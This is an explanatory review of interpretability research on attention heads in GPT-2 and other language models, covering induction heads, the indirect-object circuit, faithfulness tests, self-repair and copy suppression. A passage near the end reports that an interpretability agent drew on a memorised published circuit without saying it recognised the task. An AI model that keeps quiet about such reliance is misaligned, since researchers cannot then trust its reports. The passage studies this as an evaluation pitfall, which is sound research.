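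In the larger models, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning by this measure.

The models' predictions also changed in the way induction would produce. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

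Two things that happen at the same time may have a common cause. The models might, for example, have learned at that point to pass information between layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Olsson's team raised this objection themselves and ran an experiment that bears on it. They altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

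new kⱼ = α kⱼ + (1 − α) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of α between 0 and 1 for each head. This change does the previous-token head's job inside a single head, so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. A one-layer model can't pass information from one attention layer to another, so the result shows that models don't need general communication between layers for this gain.

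The most direct evidence came from ablation, which showed that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. In small models with feed-forward networks, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the team considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were its main cause. They had no ablations for their large models and rated the evidence there as correlational.

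The measure, which is the difference between the losses at tokens 50 and 500, has limits. Ablating most of the other heads in the small models increased it. It was about 0.4 nats for every model that had passed through the change, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better than small ones, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure leaves out.

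Olsson and colleagues also described heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that do more than repeat exact tokens. One attends from a word in a sentence to the matching part of its translation. Another helps with an invented task that labels each line by whether its first word is a month or a colour and its second an animal or a fruit, so "June grape" is labelled 1 and "blue pear" 3. This head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also pass the test on random tokens. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that induction heads can take part in more abstract tasks, but not how often they do.

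### Function-vector heads and few-shot tasks

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is narrower than falling loss. The prompt contains several solved examples followed by an unsolved one, as in "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and the model has to continue with "slow". An induction head that copies exact matches helps little here, because "slow" isn't in the prompt.

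Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another kind of head, the function-vector head, which carries information about what the task is. To find these heads, they averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then took prompts for the same task with the example answers shuffled, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". They inserted the head's average output and measured how much the correct answer's score rose:

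function-vector score = score of correct answer with the inserted output − score without it

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 after shuffled examples and 0.12 when the researcher inserts the head's average output, the head scores 0.07. The shuffled examples don't reveal the task, so the head's output must have supplied some information about it.

One study scored attention heads on induction and on function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2. In seven models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

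Removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

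The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers and then tested few-shot accuracy, whereas they selected induction heads only for where they attend. They reduced this problem by using 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to test them, so the function-vector heads mattered beyond the tasks that identified them.

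The two kinds of head also had similar effects in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the gap widened as models grew. GPT-2 small is a poor basis for deciding which kind matters more in large models, because it is near the bottom of this size range and the top 2% of its 144 heads is only about three heads.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, including GPT-2 small, removing either kind of head had no clearly larger effect than removing random heads. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both predicting later tokens in long texts and performing few-shot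 tasks. Olsson's claim holds up better for the first ability.

The two kinds of head may still be connected during training. The developers of the Pythia models published versions saved throughout training. In seven of these models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

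Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, however, so the step can't be necessary for every head. Alternatively, heads whose induction scores fall may perform both functions, with their attention spread over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial damage. A more direct test of the stepping-stone idea would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear.

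### What happens when induction heads are missing

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why models form several induction heads when one might be enough. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on a task where it saw two labelled handwritten characters, then one of them again, and had to give that character's label. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads.

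The trained model was 99.99% accurate. Removing its strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the other seven heads together could replace it. Removing any other head made almost no difference. With the other seven switched off, the strongest head still reached 98% accuracy.

Previous-token heads were redundant too. The first layer had three, and each alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. When Singh's team trained the model with only one head in the second layer, it still learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads may therefore exist because they speed up training, even if the finished model doesn't need them.

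In a study from August 2026, Wang tested for similar redundancy in GPT-2 and other language models. Wang measured copying as the loss on a block of 128 random tokens minus the loss on an exact repeat of the block. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the repeat, a gain of 12.40. After mean ablation of the five induction heads, it fell from 12.51 to 7.65, a gain of 4.86. The ablation therefore removed 61% of the original gain.

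The percentage overstates how useful the remaining ability is. A loss of 0.21 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 81% for the correct token, and a loss of 7.65 to about 1 in 2,100. The latter is still far better than the model does on the first block, but it is too low for reliable copying.

Wang also calculated composition scores for every pair of heads in different layers, kept the exceptionally high ones as links and used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into groups with many links between them. This produced five groups, which the study calls communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and L4H11. Wang removed different parts of it and compared each with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

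| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Copying gain lost (%) | Median for random sets (%) | Highest for random sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5 | 5.6 | 36.1 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Removing 30 random heads does not usually stop GPT-2 small from copying. The 24 other heads are not clearly special when only they are removed, since removing one random set of 24 did much more damage.

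Removing L4H11 alone eliminates 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 heads eliminates 13.5%. Removing all 25 together eliminates 72.9%, even though all five induction heads are still in place. One likely explanation is that other heads in the community can supply the record of the previous token when L4H11 is missing, as in Singh's model. With all 25 removed, the induction heads would have little left to match. Wang didn't test this directly, and the 25 heads could also include weaker induction heads.

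Removing the whole community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for removing the five induction heads. Some of this increase probably comes from losing copying, which is useful in ordinary text, but the community may also have other functions. Wang didn't ablate the other four communities, so the random sets are the only comparison.

In six models, removing the five heads with the highest induction scores cost between 3.6% and 63.7% of the copying gain:

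| Model | Five heads (%) | Heads in community | Whole community (%) | Random sets, same layers (%) | Random sets from outside the community (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 30 of 144 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 47 of 384 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 184 of 720 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 32 of 144 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0 | 25 of 144 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
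| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The figures for random sets are medians for sets as large as the whole community. Those for GPT-2 small differ slightly from the ones in the previous table because Wang drew new random sets. A loss above 100% means the model predicted the repeated block worse than the original.

The highest figure for five heads, 63.7%, comes from GPT-Neo-125M, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small. This figure is weak evidence about induction heads, because removing 32 random heads from outside the community also destroyed 63.5% of the model's copying gain. Removing random sets matched layer by layer, which had to include two of the community's heads, destroyed 97.1%. Wang attributes this fragility to the model's residual stream, where one dimension accounts for 43% of the variance, and reports GPT-Neo as a caveat. Without GPT-Neo, the range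 for five heads is 3.6% to 60.8%.

The 90.5% figure for Pythia-2.8B is high for a different reason. The community contains more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so a random set with the same number of heads per layer has to include many of the community's heads. On average, half the heads in each random set belonged to the community. Random sets of 443 heads from outside the community removed only 2.9% of the gain, although they didn't have the same number of heads per layer as the community.

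Removing five heads had a fairly small effect on GPT-2 medium and large. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 82% to 54%. Wang interprets this as other heads compensating. The small effect may also come from removing the same number of heads from every model, since five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. A larger model could have more induction heads, with the sixth and seventh nearly as strong as the fifth. Removing every head above a fixed induction score in each model would help separate these explanations.

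## The GPT-2 heads that pick out the indirect object

Besides repeating text, some of GPT-2's induction heads help the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small uses 26 of its 144 heads to find it.

They generated test sentences from 15 templates by filling in first names, places and objects, each a single token. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. But GPT-2 gave it an average probability of only 49%, since words such as "the" are also possible continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts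 an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token.

### From the repeated name to the answer

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads do roughly this. In the table, the "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John:

| Position | Class | Heads | Attend mainly to |
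|---|---|---|---|
| "went" | Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | First "John" |
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | First "John" |
| Second "John" | Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | "went" |
| "to" | S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Second "John" |
| "to" | Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "Mary" |
| "to" | Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "Mary" |
| "to" | Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Varies |

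At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first one, and the induction heads use that record to attend to "went". In ordinary copying, the induction heads would then raise the score of "went", but here later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John".

The remaining steps take place at "to", where the model predicts the next word. The S-inhibition heads give the second "John" 51% of their attention on average and move information about the repetition to this position. The name movers use that information in their queries, which turns their attention away from "John". They give "Mary" 59% of their attention and copy the name to the output.

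Some labels are less certain than others. L5H8 gives "went" less than 10% of its attention. L0H10 did not stand out as a duplicate-token head on repeated random tokens. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) replaced it with L0H5 when they repeated the classification in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang's team started at the output and worked back through the model. For each test sentence, they made a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then used path patching to replace the activations along individual connections with those from the second sentence, and looked for connections where this sharply lowered the logit difference.

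They first chose the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. They then concentrated on the name movers' queries as the receiver, because the values seemed only to copy names and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the later repetition of "John". This search found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

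The S-inhibition heads depend mainly on their values, which the team traced back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. They then patched the induction heads' keys at "went" and found that L4H11 and L2H2 affect them. They found no heads with a significant effect on the induction heads' queries. So in these sentences, the induction heads appear to rely on a record of the previous token rather than on pointer arithmetic.

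To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first feed-forward network and passed it through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The weights also support one of the connections, from L8H10, an S-inhibition head, to L9H6, a name mover. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from, and the overlap between L8H10's output and L9H6's queries was among the 20 largest of its kind in the model.

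### How the S-inhibition heads identify John

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or from the place where "John" first occurred. To separate these, Wang's team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is where "Mary" stood in the original. The table gives the logit difference on the original sentences after each replacement:

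| Name carried by the S-inhibition heads | Position of first "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 n

Here p is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and n is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". Pointing to the wrong position lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, and carrying the wrong name lowers it by about 2. The position seems to be relative, because adding text before the sentence made almost no difference (3.57 compared with 3.56).

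The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position of the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with ones that indicate the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When the replacement came from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position, the damage was below 8%.

The account leaves out the feed-forward networks. GPT-2 could still do the task when any one of them except the first was removed, but removing all of those after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1. The task therefore depends on at least some of them, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what they contribute.

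### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang's team applied mean ablation to all the others. They kept each of the 26 only at the positions where it has a role, leaving 1.1% of all head-position combinations intact. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names and calculated them separately for each template so that the grammar stayed the same.

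Faithfulness, one of the three criteria used to judge the circuit, measures how closely the circuit performs like the whole model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out all the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still omit heads that the model uses.

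Completeness is meant to detect such omissions. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone, and a researcher has found only one. That circuit is faithful. If the researcher removes it, however, the model still works and nothing is left of the proposed explanation. The test therefore removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the model M, and compares their logit differences, written F:

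incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, even before counting positions, so the team could test only a sample. Incompleteness scores were small when they removed random sets or whole classes. They then built sets one component at a time, choosing additions that raised the score, and some sets reached as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. One such set contained L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5 and L2H2, which come from three different classes. The circuit therefore fails the hardest test, and the mix of classes makes it hard to tell what is missing.

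The minimality test requires each head in the circuit to matter once some set of other heads has been removed. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing L8H10 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. All 26 heads changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's, but some barely passed. Removing L9H0 changed it only from 0.45 to 0.41, after the researchers had removed the name movers and negative heads. Passing is weak evidence that the intact model depends on a head, because the researchers can choose the set that makes the head look most useful.

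### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest direct effect on the answer. The drop was small because the outputs of other heads changed. Several heads that normally contribute little now raised the score of "Mary". The negative name movers lowered it less, and one of them, L10H7, even began to raise it.

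The team used an arbitrary cut-off of 2% for the heads' effect and gave the label "backup name movers" to eight of the heads that took over. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two attend more to "John".

An invented example, chosen to resemble the measured results, shows how this hides the name movers' contribution:

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Before ablation | After ablation |
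|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Backup name movers | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Negative name movers | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The name movers contribute 3.0 when measured by direct logit attribution but only 0.2 when measured by ablation, because other heads make up the remaining 2.8 when the name movers are removed. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

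In this example the negative heads provide 1.1 of the 2.8, or 39%. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured the same share for L10H7 and L11H10 in *Copy Suppression*. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads are promoting, so they suppress "Mary" less when the name movers stop promoting it.

The order of removal matters too. Wang's team took the name movers out of the circuit one by one. Removing L9H9 lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing L10H0 lowered it to 1.91. Removing L9H6 then raised it to 2.11. Tested last, L9H6 looks harmful, although in the intact model it is one of the three heads that help most. (The starting value of 2.62 comes from the paper's appendix. The faithfulness result implies 3.10.)

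### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero and so favours networks that still work with parts missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

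McGrath's team used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. When they ablated a middle layer, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward networks that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less.

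Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several models, including GPT-2 small. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

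Part of this repair involves no other head. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number when rescaling it before the unembedding. This increases the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15.0, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling multiplies the remaining 14.5 by 1.02. The logit becomes 14.79, so the measured loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This offset is a side effect of the ablation rather than a backup system, and it can be especially large with zero ablation.

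On general text, Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names while the name movers were intact, so these heads may not be reserves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other heads do not make up for the loss of previous-token or induction heads in this way, but they did not test this systematically, and GPT-2 small keeps nearly all its copying ability without L4H11.

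Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including newer ones such as Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without an ablation. The strength of the correction depends on the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the correction and make the layer look less important. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so its self-repair needs a different explanation.

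### Sentences that repeat both names

If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave "John" the higher score 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

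The model still preferred "Mary" in most cases, even though the three-step procedure would have discarded both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined why, using sentences in which "Mary" occurs two or three times:

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit | Extended ÷ model |
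|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The original circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani's team traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the duplicate-token heads, because no other name was repeated in the sentences used to find the circuit. The test ablates all other paths, including those from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore receives only the information that "John" is repeated, which in effect reveals the answer.

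The intact model lacks this help. L8H6, for example, divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the intact model, but strongly favours "John" in the isolated circuit. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John" in both, which may be why the intact model still usually chooses the correct name.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found only the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, and the new sentences required 10 more for each extra "Mary". Adding these lowered the circuit's performance to slightly below the model's. L2H2, a previous-token head, seems to help decide between the names. It attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

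The heads and their connections therefore generalise to the new sentences better than the three-step procedure does. But the new sentences closely resemble the originals, with the same two names and the same final clause.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The figure of 87% also depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

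| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the positions at which each head has a role | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which "John" comes before "Mary" | Higher than with "Mary" first |

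Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions most closely matches their claim. The median score on that test was well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even the averaging method affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives a score of 100%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got substantially higher scores.

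Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the model's own logit difference, which is the score's denominator, is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so a few extreme cases can't explain all the variation. The circuit can average 87% and still do much better or worse than the model on many sentences.

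A faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation used, because, as Miller and colleagues conclude, the ablation partly defines the task. The next word should be a name in every sentence, so mean ablation preserves that information and tests only how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit that passes this test must also include the heads that lead GPT-2 to expect a name.

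### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the task

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind and looked for the circuit again. The logit difference rose to 6.32 after one pass through the training data and to 26.83 after 100 passes.

Most of the improvement came from the original heads doing the same jobs more strongly. After three passes, the new circuit had a logit difference of 11.50, only 2.2 more than the original circuit in the same fine-tuned model. After 100 passes, the gap was 0.41 out of 26.65. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they work against the right answer. One head, L10H10, changed from a backup to a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

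Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences that ended with a random name. After three passes, "Mary" was still the top answer to a sentence about John and Mary, but its logit was 21.70, only slightly higher than the 21.40 for "Elizabeth". The name movers could no longer copy the right name. Training the model for a few passes on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

These results suggest that fine-tuning on the task tends to adjust the existing circuit rather than build a new one. They don't show that a GPT-2 trained from scratch would develop the same circuit.

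### Language models that have read about the circuit

Researchers often use this circuit to check automated methods because it is well documented. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the heads from six published studies and had it run experiments to work out their roles. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones.

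On the indirect-object task, agreement may partly reflect memorisation. When Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude to describe the circuit without running any experiments, it listed heads by number and gave their roles. It correctly named all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, but wrongly included L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. The agent never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, so a researcher could easily miss the problem.

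To see how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent was using the evidence. With less shuffling, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the results were still clear enough to interpret. Since memory may have helped, rediscovering this circuit is weak evidence that an automated method would work on an unfamiliar one.

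Haklay's team proposed a check that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's predictions. The team exchanged the QK weights of each pair of heads, and separately the OV weights, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then scored different ways of grouping the heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published classes scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. These scores are modest but independent support for the classes of Wang and colleagues. The team used only 40 sentences from the same task, and heads that are interchangeable on those sentences may behave differently on other text.

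## What heads do on ordinary text

Researchers named the heads in the indirect-object circuit for what they do in sentences about one person giving something to another. A head that moves names in those sentences may do something broader, or something unrelated, on other text. To find out, researchers examine the heads on large samples of ordinary text, often from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

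### L10H7 and copy suppression

Wang's team called L10H7 a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. In their sentences this looks like a defect, since the name is the right answer. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues showed that it is one case of a more general behaviour, which they call copy suppression. The behaviour has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
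2. L10H7 attends from the current token to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

McDougall's team looked at the 5% of predictions in OpenWebText where L10H7 helped GPT-2 most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. They used the logit lens to see what the model was predicting just before the head acted. This method multiplies an intermediate residual stream by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final residual stream. They counted a case as copy suppression if one of the model's top ten predictions already appeared in the text, was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met all three conditions. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the head lowers the score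 of a second "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess", where the correct next word is "passwords".

L10H7's weights suggest that, for most of the vocabulary, the head attends to earlier copies of a token the model is predicting and lowers that token's score. The researchers passed each token on its own through the first feed-forward network and then L10H7's OV circuit. For 84.7% of tokens, the input token was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the key with the highest score belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when the query came from the token itself rather than from a prediction of it. This suggests that the head does more than match similar vectors, which could otherwise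 explain the result because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They restricted its output so that attending to a token could only lower that token's own score. They also kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far GPT-2's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

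effect explained = 1 − (change with the restricted head ÷ change with the head's direct effect ablated)

If ablation changes the predictions by 0.020 on average and the restricted head changes them by 0.005, the mechanism explains 1 − 0.005 / 0.020 = 75% of the effect. The measured results were:

| Restriction | Measure | Effect explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | KL divergence | 81.1 |
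| Attention only | KL divergence | 95.2 |
| Both | KL divergence | 76.9 |
| Both | Net change in loss | 82 |
| Both | Absolute change in loss | 45 |

The last two rows differ because L10H7 hurts GPT-2's predictions almost as often as it helps them. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the net figure but add up in the absolute figure.

L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but it is less impressive because many of the other heads also kept more than half of their effect under these restrictions. The test also uses L10H7's real attention weights, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head attends in each case. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the weights using only the model's prediction of each token, the explained share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related words and fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

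Copy suppression is a good description of L10H7's main role on web text, but the simplest version of the mechanism is incomplete. The head often suppresses a variant of the token it attends to, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

The broader description also explains why researchers using different tests gave such heads different names. Olsson's team had described heads that, on repeated text, lower the score of the token that should come next. L10H7 does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small when the text is repeated random tokens. It would be called an anti-induction head on random tokens and a negative name mover on sentences about John and Mary, but in both cases it suppresses a prediction that other heads copied from earlier in the text.

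L10H7 and L11H10 provide 39% of the self-repair on the name task, which copy suppression also explains. Without the name movers, there is less copying for these two heads to suppress. The two heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is missing, the copied prediction remains until layer 11, where L11H10 suppresses it more strongly. Backup name movers use a different mechanism, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it.

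It is unclear why training produces such a head. It may reduce overconfidence, since L10H7 makes GPT-2 less confident, and removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. It may also compensate for early heads that copy words too readily. In GPT-2 medium, the QK test picked out two of the three heads that work most against the right answer on the name task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models.

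### Successor heads

Copy suppression shows that a head's role can be broader than the task that revealed it. A head can also have several roles in addition to the one researchers found. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that map a token to the next one in a familiar series, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2".

Their test uses only the model's weights. For a token t, they calculated the scores that a head would add if it attended only to t:

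scores = W_U (W_O W_V) MLP₀(t)

Here MLP₀(t) is the output of the first feed-forward network for t, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. The researchers ran this test on eight kinds of series: numerals from 1 to 200, number words, ordinal words such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens.

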